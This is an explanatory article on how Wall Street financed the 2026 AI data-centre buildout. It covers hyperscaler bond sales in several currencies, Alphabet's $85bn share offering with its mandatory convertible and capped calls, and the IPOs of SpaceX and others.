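# How Wall Street funded the AI buildout in June 2026: bonds, share sales and IPOs

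## What happened in June 2026, and why did AI companies need outside money?

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the power supply to run them. The AI buildout is the construction of these centres and the purchase of the chips and power. Much of the money comes from five American technology companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's owner), Microsoft and Oracle. Investors call them hyperscalers because of the scale of their computing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are younger companies that use much of the capacity.

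For years most hyperscalers paid for data centres with cash from their older businesses. By the first half of June 2026, they and their suppliers and customers were raising money from investors through almost every kind of financing. American companies raised or agreed more than $100bn within a few days, according to a Financial Times count reported on 14 June in *Американські компанії залучили $100 млрд на хвилі інвестицій у ШІ та IPO*, an article on the Ukrainian business site Економічна правда. The two largest deals were a $75bn share sale by SpaceX, a rocket company with plans for AI data centres, and $35bn of debt for Anthropic. Bankers were also preparing more than $40bn of debt for a deal unrelated to AI, Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros Discovery.

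### Shares, bonds and the banks that sell them

A company that needs outside money can sell part of itself or it can borrow.

A share is a slice of ownership that gives the buyer a claim on future profits, and the company never has to pay the money back. Companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange sell them in private rounds to funds and other large investors. On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65bn private round that valued the company at $965bn, including the new money. A company's first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Fortune (2026) reported that before SpaceX's sale, the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that IPOs would raise $225bn in 2026, compared with $44bn in 2025.

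Issuing new shares dilutes existing investors' stakes. If an investor owns ten of a company's 100 shares and the company issues 25 more, those ten shares fall from 10% of the company to 8%. The investor may still gain, because 8% of a larger company can be worth more than 10% of a smaller one. That depends on what the company does with the money. A data centre takes time to build and longer to pay for itself, and in the meantime the company divides the same profit among more shares.

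A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest on fixed dates and repays the sum at the end. Bondholders are paid before shareholders but gain nothing extra if the business does well, so they care mainly about whether the borrower can pay. Credit rating agencies such as S&P Global and Moody's grade borrowers on that ability. The upper half of their scale is called investment grade. Borrowers in the lower half, called high yield or speculative grade, are riskier and pay higher interest. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much high-yield debt they hold, so a borrower that falls below investment grade loses a large group of lenders.

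Amazon borrowed C$14bn on 8 June, a record for the Canadian corporate bond market, according to *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (Smith, 2026). According to Transport Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*, the longest of the bonds run for 30 years and yield 110 basis points (1.1 percentage points) more than government bonds of similar length. This gap, called the spread, is about 5 basis points smaller than Amazon's bankers had first discussed with buyers. A spread that narrows during a sale is usually a sign of ample demand.

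Investment banks underwrite most of these sales. They look for buyers, agree on a price with the company and usually buy the whole issue and resell it at once. Trendlyne's *Mega IPOs deliver a windfall for US investment banks* (2026) puts the fees of SpaceX's underwriters at about $500m, or 0.7% of the proceeds. In July, four large American banks reported very strong underwriting revenue for the second quarter, according to Axios' *Wall Street banks reap windfall from stock and debt sales* (2026). The banks collect these fees whether or not the buildout ever makes money, as the technology news site Tech Defused pointed out, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it will.

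The banks that underwrite a share sale often get an over-allotment option, or greenshoe, which lets them buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. They sell more shares than the basic offer contains. If the price then rises, they use the option to get the extra shares. If it falls, they buy them in the market instead, which supports the price. In its June share sale, Alphabet (2026) planned to give its banks 30 days to buy up to $2.25bn of shares on top of a $15bn offer, or 15% more. A 15% option on SpaceX's $75bn share sale would add about $11bn, consistent with the $86bn total that Azhar and Anand of Reuters reported in July.

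Private credit consists of loans from investment funds and insurers, outside the banks and the public bond markets. The two sides negotiate directly, so they can tailor a loan to an unusual borrower or unusual collateral, such as computer chips. The loans rarely trade, and outsiders learn less about them than about public bonds. Goldman Sachs (2026) said private credit, infrastructure funds and the high-yield market were filling the gap between what AI companies spend and what ordinary corporate bonds supply.

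### Why profits no longer covered the bill

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. Profit is different because accountants spread the price of a server over its working life, as depreciation, rather than deducting it all at once in the year of purchase.

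A cloud company can report a profit in a year when it spends more cash than it brings in. For example, a hypothetical company might bring in $100m of cash a year after wages, electricity and other running costs, and buy $150m of servers that should last five years. Its accounts spread the price of the servers over those five years, so only $30m counts as a cost in the first year, and the company reports a profit of $70m before tax. But it has spent $50m more cash than it brought in, and has to find that money from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

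If the business grows by 23% the next year and spending on servers grows by 70%, cash from customers reaches $123m and the new servers cost $255m. Depreciation on both batches of servers is $81m, so profit is $42m, while the cash shortfall grows to $132m.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, fitted exponential trends to the five hyperscalers' quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and cash capital expenditure by about 70%. On those trends, the companies' combined capital expenditure overtakes their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, at which point their combined free cash flow falls to zero. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow and Amazon's was doing so, while Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's in the third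 quarter of 2028. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation, not a forecast. Changing the starting point of the fit moves the combined date between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and the method leaves out any extra cash the new data centres may earn.

Amazon had the same problem as the invented company, on a larger scale. In the twelve months to 31 March 2026, it made a net profit of $90.8bn and its operations generated $148.5bn of cash (Amazon, 2026). It spent $151.0bn on property and equipment and got $3.7bn back through sales and incentives. That left free cash flow of $1.2bn, down from $25.9bn a year earlier. Profit also overstated the money available to spend, because the first quarter alone included $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, and those gains provided no cash for servers.

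Even so, Amazon was borrowing before it needed the money. It raised $53.4bn of long-term debt in the first quarter, against $0.7bn in the same quarter of 2025, and ended March with $104.7bn of cash, $14.6bn more than at the start of the year. The amount it owed for equipment it had already acquired rose by $9.9bn in those three months, so it had more bills to pay. Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $7.6bn for the twelve months to the end of June.

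Alphabet was close to the same point. It planned to spend $180bn to $190bn in 2026, and its operations had generated $174bn in the year to March. For the five companies together, Bank of America expected capital expenditure to take about 90% of operating cash flow in 2026, up from 65% in 2025, according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026). At 90%, the group's combined cash flow would still cover its capital expenditure, but Oracle could not draw on Microsoft's spare cash, and each company also had to cover dividends, share buybacks, acquisitions and maturing debt. By September, Bank of America found free cash flow negative at every main hyperscaler except Microsoft, according to 许's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

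The same Bank of America research helps explain why the hyperscalers borrowed before they sold shares. It put the cost of their debt at about 5% a year after tax and the cost of equity, the return shareholders require, at more than 11%. Borrowing has a limit, though, because each new bond adds to the interest bill and may weaken the borrower's credit rating. By the time Alphabet turned to a share sale, it had raised more than $85bn of debt in a year. It described the mix of debt and equity as a way to fund its plans while keeping a healthy balance sheet.

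### The Wall Street Journal's report of 8 June

Sam Goldfarb's Wall Street Journal article, *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* (2026), is the most widely repeated account of the rush. It cites figures from the data firm Dealogic showing that hyperscalers had sold $159bn of bonds worldwide since January, compared with $108bn in all of 2025 and $17bn in 2024. Every hyperscaler except Microsoft had turned to the bond market in 2025. Data-centre developers had raised billions more in high-yield bonds, and younger cloud companies were borrowing from banks and private-credit funds to buy chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no older business to fund them, had each raised more than $100bn from venture capital investors.

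Goldfarb reported that many investors expected the buildout to get messy, with companies overspending and Wall Street eventually weeding out the losers. A more immediate worry was that the new shares might lower prices through dilution, which Goldfarb named as one possible factor in a fall in technology shares the week before. NDTV's *Bond Issuance, Equity Raise And IPOs* (2026), a summary of the report for Indian readers, opened with investors' eagerness to fund AI companies and then gave the same worries.

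Goldfarb judged that demand had so far "generally defied the skeptics". The spread on American corporate bonds was near its lowest in decades. Technology shares in the S&P 500 had risen 31% since the start of April. Investors pointed to heavy business spending on AI tools and to Anthropic, which was on course to double its quarterly revenue to $10.9bn and, at least for a time, to take in more than it spent on training and running its models.

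Low spreads are good evidence that lenders expect repayment. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies are overspending, because Amazon can repay its bonds from its shops, advertising and existing cloud customers even if some new data centres stand half empty. Lenders were already demanding higher spreads where repayment depended more on AI. Oracle's bonds traded roughly in line with the best speculative-grade bonds, despite its investment-grade rating. The 31% rise in share prices in little more than two months would fit either a successful buildout or a bubble.

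Investors could also buy without believing that the spending was wise. Ayako Yoshioka, an investment strategist at Wealth Enhancement, told Goldfarb that companies would probably build too much in the end and that share prices would then fall, but she thought there was still time to invest because the buildout was so large. An investor who holds both views can plan to sell before prices fall, but not everyone can sell at once.

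### How much the companies planned to spend in 2026

Goldfarb put the year's spending by four big technology companies at more than $670bn, a larger share of the economy than the railway expansion of the 1850s. Two days later, Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) cited a Barron's count of about $750bn for five companies.

Oracle, the fifth company, accounts for about half of the difference. Richter's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* listed Oracle's plan at $42bn earlier in the year. Most of the rest is probably because the estimates were made at different times and the companies kept raising their plans. In February the four largest spenders forecast about $650bn, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). After the first-quarter results at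 the end of April, Fortune (2026) wrote that the same four could pass $700bn, up from about $410bn in 2025.

| Company | Earlier 2026 plan, as listed by Richter | Plan after first-quarter results |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | about $200bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $180–190bn |
| Meta | $135bn | $125–145bn |
| Microsoft | $145–150bn | about $190bn |
| Sum of the four | $655–670bn | $695–725bn |
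| Sum with Oracle at $42bn | $697–712bn | $737–767bn |

The Journal's figure is at the top of the older range for four companies, and the Barron's figure is in the middle of the newer range for five. Microsoft made the largest change. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure revenue up 40% in fiscal Q3*, its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25bn of the $190bn to higher component prices, so part of the increase bought no additional computing power.

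Definitions also differ. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which work like buying equipment in instalments, while Epoch AI leaves leases out. Some counts follow financial years, and Microsoft's ends in June. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected the five to spend more than $690bn in their 2026 financial years, while GlobalCapital gave $775bn for 2026. All of these totals include some spending on things other than AI, although Richter judged that most of the money was for AI.

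The spending plans held up after June. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that Amazon had raised its plan, and AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026) put Meta's at $135bn to $145bn after the third quarter.

Outside money was still the smaller part of the funding. The five companies had raised $255bn in shares and bonds by early June, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence figures reported by Axios. That was more than twice the total for all of 2025 and about a third of what they planned to spend in 2026.

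### Timeline, 28 May to 15 June 2026

A large deal has several dates. For example, Alphabet announced its share sale on 1 June, and buyers received the ordinary shares on 4 June, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), a law firm's note. The dates below are announcement or filing dates, except those for Amazon's bond sale and SpaceX's first day of trading. For two deals, the source is 鲍's *AI天量募资不断！华尔街“大秀财技”，投资者热情响应*, also published by Wallstreetcn.

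- 28 May: Anthropic announced its $65bn private round.
- 1 June: Alphabet announced share sales of $80bn, which it soon enlarged to about $85bn.
- 1 June: Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO, Tech Defused reported.
- 1–5 June: Alphabet filed to borrow $1bn in California's municipal bond market, according to Goldfarb.
- 8 June: Amazon sold C$14bn (about US$10bn) of bonds, Smith reported.
- 9 June: Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced a financing platform whose first deal was $35bn of debt for Anthropic's chips, according to 鲍.
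- About 9 June: the server maker Super Micro announced plans to sell $7bn of shares, 鲍 reported.
- By 12 June: OpenAI filed for an IPO, according to Економічна правда.
- By 12 June: Oracle had plans to raise another $40bn, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last 5 Years* (2026).
- 12 June: SpaceX shares began trading after its $75bn IPO, Економічна правда reported.

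## How did Alphabet raise $85 billion in shares, and how much of it was for AI?

On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced a plan to raise $80bn by selling shares. On 2 June it priced the public offerings and enlarged them, which raised the total to $84.75bn, widely quoted as $85bn. By 4 June the underwriters had fully exercised their over-allotment options to buy more shares, and Cleary Gottlieb, which represented Alphabet in the sale, put the final size at $90bn.

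Alphabet received only about $50bn of this in June. The other $40bn was the most it could raise by selling shares later, and it planned to use most of that money to pay taxes on employees' shares.

### What Alphabet sold

| Part | Plan on 1 June | At pricing on 2 June | With the banks' options | Planned use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | $15bn | $18bn | $20.7bn | General corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure |
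| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $15bn | $16.75bn | $19.25bn | The same, plus the cost of capped calls |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | General corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure |
| At-the-market programme | up to $40bn | up to $40bn | up to $40bn | Mainly taxes on employees' shares |
| Total | $80bn | $84.75bn | $89.95bn | |

Alphabet has two classes of listed ordinary shares, Class A with votes and Class C without. In its pricing release, Alphabet (2026) priced the public offer at $355.20 per Class A share and $351.80 per Class C share, and offered equal numbers of each. The banks' options then added $2.7bn of ordinary shares (7.6m shares) and $2.5bn of preferred stock.

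Berkshire Hathaway, the insurance and investment group that Warren Buffett built, bought $5bn of each class directly from Alphabet in a private placement. It paid $351.81 per Class A share and $348.20 per Class C share, about 1% less than public investors paid. Alphabet published Berkshire's prices a day before it set the public ones, so the gap may reflect a change in the market more than a negotiated discount.

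### How the mandatory convertible works

Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a fixed dividend for some years and then turns into ordinary shares, so Alphabet never has to repay the buyers in cash. Each preferred share has a face value of $1,000, and Alphabet sold them in twentieths, called depositary shares, for $50 each. Half of the issue converts into Class A shares and half into Class C. The figures below are for $1,000 of the Class A version.

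Until May 2029, the holder earns 6.25% a year, or $62.50, in quarterly instalments that Alphabet can pay in cash or new shares. The first preferred dividend was $12.15 because it covered less than a full quarter. Eleven full payments of about $15.63 follow, for a total of about $184. The ordinary shares pay $0.22 a quarter, or 0.25% a year on the June offer price.

Dividends on the whole issue cost about $1.2bn a year. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives third-quarter net income of $26.47bn, of which $26.17bn was available to ordinary shareholders. The $0.3bn difference is one quarter's preferred dividend.

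Conversion depends on the average price of Class A shares over 20 trading days shortly before 15 May 2029. Averaging makes it harder for one unusual day to decide the outcome. The holder receives between 2.2520 and 2.8160 shares for each $1,000:

- If the average is about $355 or less, the holder gets the maximum, 2.8160 shares. That is about as many as $1,000 would have bought in the June offer, so the holder bears the whole fall in the price.
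- If the average is between about $355 and $444, the holder gets however many shares are worth $1,000.
- If the average is above about $444, which is 25% more than the offer price, the holder gets the minimum, 2.2520 shares, and gains from any further rise.

The table compares this with spending $1,000 on ordinary Class A shares at the offer price. The lowest price, $284, is roughly Class A's closing price on 29 October.

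| Average Class A price in 2029 | Shares received | Value of those shares | Value plus $184 of dividends | $1,000 of ordinary shares bought in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $284 | 2.8160 | $800 | $984 | $800 |
| $400 | 2.5000 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,126 |
| $500 | 2.2520 | $1,126 | $1,310 | $1,408 |

At the current rate, the ordinary shares would also pay about $7 in dividends over the period. Including those dividends, they would return more than the preferred stock only if the average price in 2029 is above about $418. The preferred stock therefore suits an investor who wants income and expects a modest rise, or who wants some compensation if the price falls. At $284, the preferred dividends would recover nearly all of the loss.

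Alphabet pays more than $3.5bn in dividends over the three years. In return, if the share price rises by 25% or more, it issues a fifth fewer shares than it would if the price stayed flat or fell.

### The capped call

Alphabet also paid banks and other institutions $1.0bn for capped calls, to limit dilution if its share price rose a lot. A call option gives its owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the market price rises above it. A capped call stops gaining value once the share price reaches a set limit, which makes it cheaper than an ordinary call. Alphabet can take its gains in its own shares, which would offset some of the shares it issues when the preferred stock converts.

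The option's upper limit for Class A shares is $532.67, 50% above the offer price. The pricing release does not give the price at which the option starts to pay. Such options commonly start at the share price above which the preferred stockholder begins to gain, here about $444. If this one does, then at a share price of $500 a holder of $1,000 of preferred stock receives shares worth $1,126, and Alphabet gets back shares worth $126. Alphabet therefore issues a net two shares, worth $1,000.

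On the same assumption, the capped calls could return at most about $3.8bn, nearly four times their cost. They would return nothing if Alphabet's shares stayed below $444, and Alphabet would bear the cost of any rise above the upper limit.

The sellers of the options protect themselves by trading Alphabet's shares. Alphabet warned that these trades could support the share price around the time of the sale, and that later trades could raise or lower it, including during the 20 days that determine the conversion.

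### How much did the sale dilute existing shareholders?

Alphabet had 12,116m shares at the end of March, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter. The estimates below start from that number. The lower end of each range assumes a higher share price, which means issuing fewer shares to raise the same money.

| Source of new shares | New shares | Increase on 12,116m |
|---|---|---|
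| Public offer and Berkshire, June 2026 | 87m | 0.7% |
| Conversion of the preferred stock, 2029 | 44–54m | 0.4% |
| At-the-market programme, if Alphabet sells all $40bn at $355 or at $284 | 113–141m | 0.9–1.2% |
| Total | 243–282m | 2.0–2.3% |

An investor who owned 1% of Alphabet before the sale would end up with about 0.98%. If the new money earned nothing, profit per share would be about 2% lower. The capped calls could reduce this dilution slightly, and preferred dividends paid in shares would increase it.

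The number of Alphabet shares in issue rose by 114m in the second quarter, to 12,230m. The June sale accounts for 87m of the increase, and most of the rest probably went to employees.

Alphabet had also stopped buying back its own shares, which affected the share count more than the June sale did. In the first half of 2025 it spent $28.3bn on buybacks and retired 164m shares. In the first half of 2026 it bought none, although its board had authorised another $69.5bn. Ending buybacks saved nearly as much cash as the $30.5bn Alphabet received for its ordinary shares in June.

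### Selling shares to cover employees' taxes

An at-the-market programme lets a listed company sell new shares on the exchange in small amounts at the current price. Alphabet's sales agents are Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley. Alphabet decides when and how much to sell, and does not have to sell any shares. It can therefore wait for a better price, but it cannot know in advance how much it will raise. By the end of June it had sold no shares under the programme.

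The stated purpose was an administrative change in how Alphabet handles taxes on employees' shares. Alphabet pays its staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. When the shares arrive, or "vest", the employee owes tax on their value.

If an employee is due 100 shares worth $355 each and the tax rate is 40%, Alphabet withholds 40 shares, gives the employee 60 and pays the tax authorities $14,200 in cash. Alphabet never issues the 40 withheld shares, so it spends cash and avoids some dilution.

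Under the new arrangement, the employee still receives 60 shares and Alphabet still pays the tax, but Alphabet also sells about 40 new shares on the market to recover the $14,200. Those new shares dilute existing shareholders. The result resembles a "sell to cover" plan, in which employees receive all of their shares and sell some to pay the tax.

In June, Alphabet expected to use about $30bn from the programme for taxes due in 2026. Its net payments related to share awards were $12.1bn in the first half, up from $5.7bn a year earlier. A full-year total of $30bn would leave about $18bn for the second half.

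The sales can still help pay for data centres. Without them, Alphabet would have to take the tax money from its profits, savings or borrowing. If new shareholders supply $30bn, Alphabet can spend $30bn of its other cash on servers, acquisitions, dividends or anything else.

### How much of the money was for AI?

By a strict count, which includes only the money that Alphabet itself linked to AI, the company raised about $48.5bn for AI. After fees, it received $30.5bn from ordinary shares and $19.0bn from preferred stock, and it spent $1.0bn of this on the capped calls. The $48.5bn is less than Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter.

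Even this figure is a maximum. Alphabet said the money was for "general corporate purposes", including capital expenditure on AI infrastructure and computing, and did not reserve a particular sum for data centres. In the first half of 2026 it also spent $33.7bn on acquisitions and intangible assets, mostly to buy Wiz, a cybersecurity company, and another $22.1bn on stakes in private companies. Alphabet completed the Wiz purchase in March, before the share sale, but used cash that could otherwise have paid for servers.

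A broader count would add the at-the-market programme, because it frees cash. About $10bn of the programme's $40bn was not needed for the 2026 taxes, and Alphabet could also use that money for general purposes. Counting the whole programme brings the total to almost $90bn before costs. But by the same logic, ending the buybacks also funded AI, and the $85bn headline figure does not include that saving.

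About $50bn is therefore the better estimate of the new money Alphabet raised for purposes that included AI. The $85bn figure also includes a programme that Alphabet had not yet used and that was mainly meant to replace cash spent on taxes.

The tax arrangement does not improve Alphabet's free cash flow, because the company records both the tax payments and the proceeds of share sales as financing. Alphabet therefore has to cover the tax payments in addition to any shortfall in free cash flow.

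### What happened in the third quarter

Alphabet's capital expenditure overtook its operating cash flow in the second quarter, and the gap widened in the third. Epoch AI's trend lines had not projected this crossover until early 2027. Kataria (2026) reported in *Alphabet postQ* that Alphabet also raised its spending forecast in July.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
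|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $45.8bn | $39.1bn | $42.3bn | $127.1bn |
| Capital expenditure | $35.7bn | $44.9bn | $51.4bn | $132.0bn |
| Free cash flow | $10.1bn | –$5.9bn | –$9.1bn | –$4.8bn |

The third-quarter figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), which reports Alphabet's results. They agree with Alphabet's half-year filing, since subtracting first-half operating cash flow of $84.9bn from the nine-month total leaves the same $42.3bn for the third quarter.

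Alphabet sold $12.4bn of stock in the quarter, almost certainly through the at-the-market programme, since it had completed the other parts of the June sale. That would leave $27.6bn of the programme unused. It also sold $28.7bn of notes, a form of bond. The stock and notes together raised $41.1bn, more than four times the shortfall in free cash flow, so Alphabet was also raising money for its other bills or building up its reserves.

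Heavy spending on data centres only partly explains the shortfall. Operating cash flow also fell 13% from a year earlier, even though operating profit rose 30%. According to Rijo, changes in working capital, such as unpaid customer bills and unsold goods, absorbed $17.4bn. Without them, operating cash flow would have been $59.7bn, enough to cover the quarter's capital expenditure.

Alphabet should get some of that cash back by selling its inventory, which grew from $2.4bn at the end of 2025 to $13.3bn at the end of September. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but it had begun to sell complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and may have been building up stock for those sales. If so, customers will eventually pay for much of the inventory, whereas Alphabet has to earn back the cost of its data centres over years.

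Alphabet's spending will probably keep growing faster than these one-off effects fade. Rijo calculated that the company needed to spend another $63bn to $73bn in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. That implies a full-year total of $195bn to $205bn, up from the $180bn to $190bn planned in June.

*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) put Alphabet's expected spending for 2027 at $300bn. Alphabet had forecast only a significant increase. Its operations generated about $180bn in the twelve months to September, so spending $300bn would leave $120bn to find from growth, savings, lenders or shareholders. The June sale raised less than half of that $120bn.

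Alphabet has already signed many of the contracts. Its purchase commitments rose from $811.0bn to $924.4bn in the three months to the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres, rose from $85.2bn to $130.5bn. The purchase commitments also cover electricity and content such as video rights, and the payments run over many years.

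### Why the shares fell below the offer price

Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, the day after the results, and closed at $283.82, as EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reported. That was 20% below the June offer price. The shares were already 8.5% below the offer price before the results, when they closed at $324.89 on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Berkshire's $5bn of Class A shares was worth about $4.0bn after the fall.

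Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, blamed the way Alphabet was paying for AI rather than demand for AI. He wrote that the company was using "shareholders' money instead of its own cash", which overstates the change. Operating cash still covered 82% of capital expenditure in the quarter, and Alphabet raised more than twice as much from notes as from shares. But Lango was right that Alphabet could no longer pay for the buildout from its operations alone.

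Investors had other reasons to sell, so the share price alone doesn't show whether they were worried about the financing or about Google Search. Search revenue grew by 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter and below the 15% that analysts expected. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that lower advertising income from AI Mode, its AI search product, had slowed growth, but Google did not say by how much. Alphabet also recorded an $8.7bn loss on its stakes in other companies. However, Google Cloud, which rents out much of the new computing capacity, doubled its revenue to $30.7bn and tripled its operating profit to $11.1bn.

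The lower price means that further share sales would dilute existing shareholders more. At $284, Alphabet would have to issue about 97m shares to raise the remaining $27.6bn, compared with 78m at the June offer price. The effect is weaker for money raised to cover employees' taxes, because the tax bill falls along with the value of the shares. Money raised for anything else, including data centres, has no such offset.

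## How did Big Tech sell bonds on three continents?

Before its share sale, Alphabet sold about $52bn of bonds between February and May, in US dollars, pounds, Swiss francs, euros, Canadian dollars and yen. By 8 June Amazon had sold about $67bn in four currencies, and Meta had sold $25bn in dollars. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in AI data centres, sold $25bn of bonds on 15 June.

These amounts fit Dealogic's count of $159bn for the hyperscalers, reported in *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold almost exactly that much before Amazon's Canadian sale on 8 June. Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* put Alphabet's total at close to $60bn, but it appeared before the yen sale closed, and the final sizes add up to less.

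### How a large bond sale runs

A company first hires banks to manage the sale. Together they choose the currency, the approximate size and the maturities (the dates when the company must repay). Most large sales have several parts, called tranches, with different maturities, so a fund that may need its cash soon can buy three-year bonds and an insurer with pensions to pay in 2056 can buy 30-year ones.

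IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) and Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* give the details of Amazon's dollar sale on 10 March, which went through the usual steps:

1. At about 7:30 in the morning in New York, the banks announced the sale and began to collect orders.
2. They proposed a first spread for each tranche. For the 50-year bond this was about 155 basis points over US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Banks usually start high to draw investors in.
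3. Investors replied with the amounts they wanted. The banks recorded these in an order book, which grew to about $126bn.
4. The banks then cut the spread on the 50-year bond to 130 basis points, and Amazon sold $37bn of bonds instead of the $25bn to $30bn it had first planned.
5. The banks divided the bonds among the investors and set the interest rates by adding each final spread to the yield on Treasuries at that moment.
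6. Buyers pay and receive their bonds a few days later, at settlement. When Alphabet sold dollar bonds on Monday 9 February, it scheduled settlement for that Friday, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

An order book overstates demand because investors who expect to get only a third of what they order often order three times what they want, and some withdraw when the spread falls. The banks chose the starting spread from which the 25-basis-point cut was measured, so the cut was not a saving against the market price.

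A better test is the new-issue concession, the extra yield on a new bond over the same company's existing bonds. If Amazon's existing ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 70 basis points and it sells new ones at 75, the concession is five basis points. A Bloomberg columnist thought Amazon had priced its March bonds cheaply because investors faced such a large supply (*Amazon's Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap*, Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

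War in the Middle East had shut the market for new US bonds the day before Amazon's sale. Amazon's banks sold the dollar bonds first to set the tone, then €14.5bn of euro bonds a day later. Together they raised $53.8bn, more than any earlier corporate bond sale. The banks earned $84.7m on the dollar bonds, about 0.23% of the amount those bonds raised and a third of the rate SpaceX paid for its IPO.

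Alphabet's yen bond sale in May took most of a week. Its finance team and bankers started as early as 3am US time, and the banks passed the order book from Tokyo to London to New York and back, Bloomberg reported.

### What ten basis points cost

Ten basis points on a $10bn bond cost $10m a year, or $100m over ten years and $300m over 30. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of the 30-year cost is about $154m.

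This is a small sum for one sale. Amazon planned to spend $10m about every 26 minutes in 2026. But the spread on one sale becomes the starting point for the next, and the hyperscalers expected to return often. John Servidea, co-head of investment-grade financing at JPMorgan, told IFR that they might sell as much as $400bn of public debt in 2026. Ten basis points on that would cost them $400m a year.

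### The sales up to mid-June

| Date in 2026 | Borrower | Size | In US dollars | Tranches | Longest maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Alphabet | $20bn | $20bn | 7 | 40 years |
| 10 February | Alphabet | £5.5bn | $7.5bn | 5 | 100 years |
| 10 February | Alphabet | CHF 3.055bn | $4.0bn | 5 | 25 years |
| 10 March | Amazon | $37bn | $37bn | 11 | 50 years |
| 11 March | Amazon | €14.5bn | $16.8bn | 8 | 38 years |
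| 30 April | Meta | $25bn | $25bn | 6 | 40 years |
| 5 May | Alphabet | €9bn | $10.6bn | 6 | 37 years |
| 5 May | Alphabet | C$8.5bn | $6.2bn | 4 | 30 years |
| Week of 11 May | Amazon | CHF 2.82bn | $3.6bn | 6 | 25 years |
| 15 May | Alphabet | ¥576.5bn | $3.6bn | 7 | 40 years |
| 8 June | Amazon | C$14bn | $10.0bn | 5 | 30 years |
| 15 June | Nvidia | $25bn | $25bn | 7 | 30 years |

Lenders want a higher spread on longer loans because more can go wrong. Alphabet's dollar bonds had a spread of 27 basis points for the three-year bond, 63 for the ten-year and 95 for the 40-year, according to MNI's *Corporate Bond Update* (2026). Spreads on Amazon's Canadian bonds ranged from 40 basis points for the three-year bond to 110 for the 30-year, Smith reported.

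Fukase reported in *Alphabet sells biggest yen bond on record by foreign issuer* that Alphabet paid 50 basis points over mid-swaps on its five-year yen bonds. Mid-swaps are market interest rates that serve as the usual benchmark outside the US, so this spread is not directly comparable with a spread over government bonds. Amazon enlarged its Swiss franc sale several times as orders came in, and the spreads ended near the middle of the ranges its bankers had first suggested, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts*.

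Meta had a harder time. It paid higher spreads than in October on nearly all of its six tranches, and orders peaked at $96bn, down from about $125bn for October's $30bn sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Investors still ordered almost four times as many bonds as Meta sold. Meta's bankers opened talks on the 40-year bond at a spread of up to 180 basis points, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Commences Six-Part High-Grade US Debt Sale* (2026). Spreads usually fall from that starting point, but Alphabet's final spread in February was about half that.

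Early reports put Nvidia's bond sale, its first since 2021, at $20bn. The company increased it to $25bn after orders reached $85bn, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25b in first corporate bond sale in five years* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia wants to raise at least $20bn with its first bond issue* (2026) reported that the spread first discussed for the longest bonds was about 90 basis points, and that one purpose of the sale was to refinance older debt.

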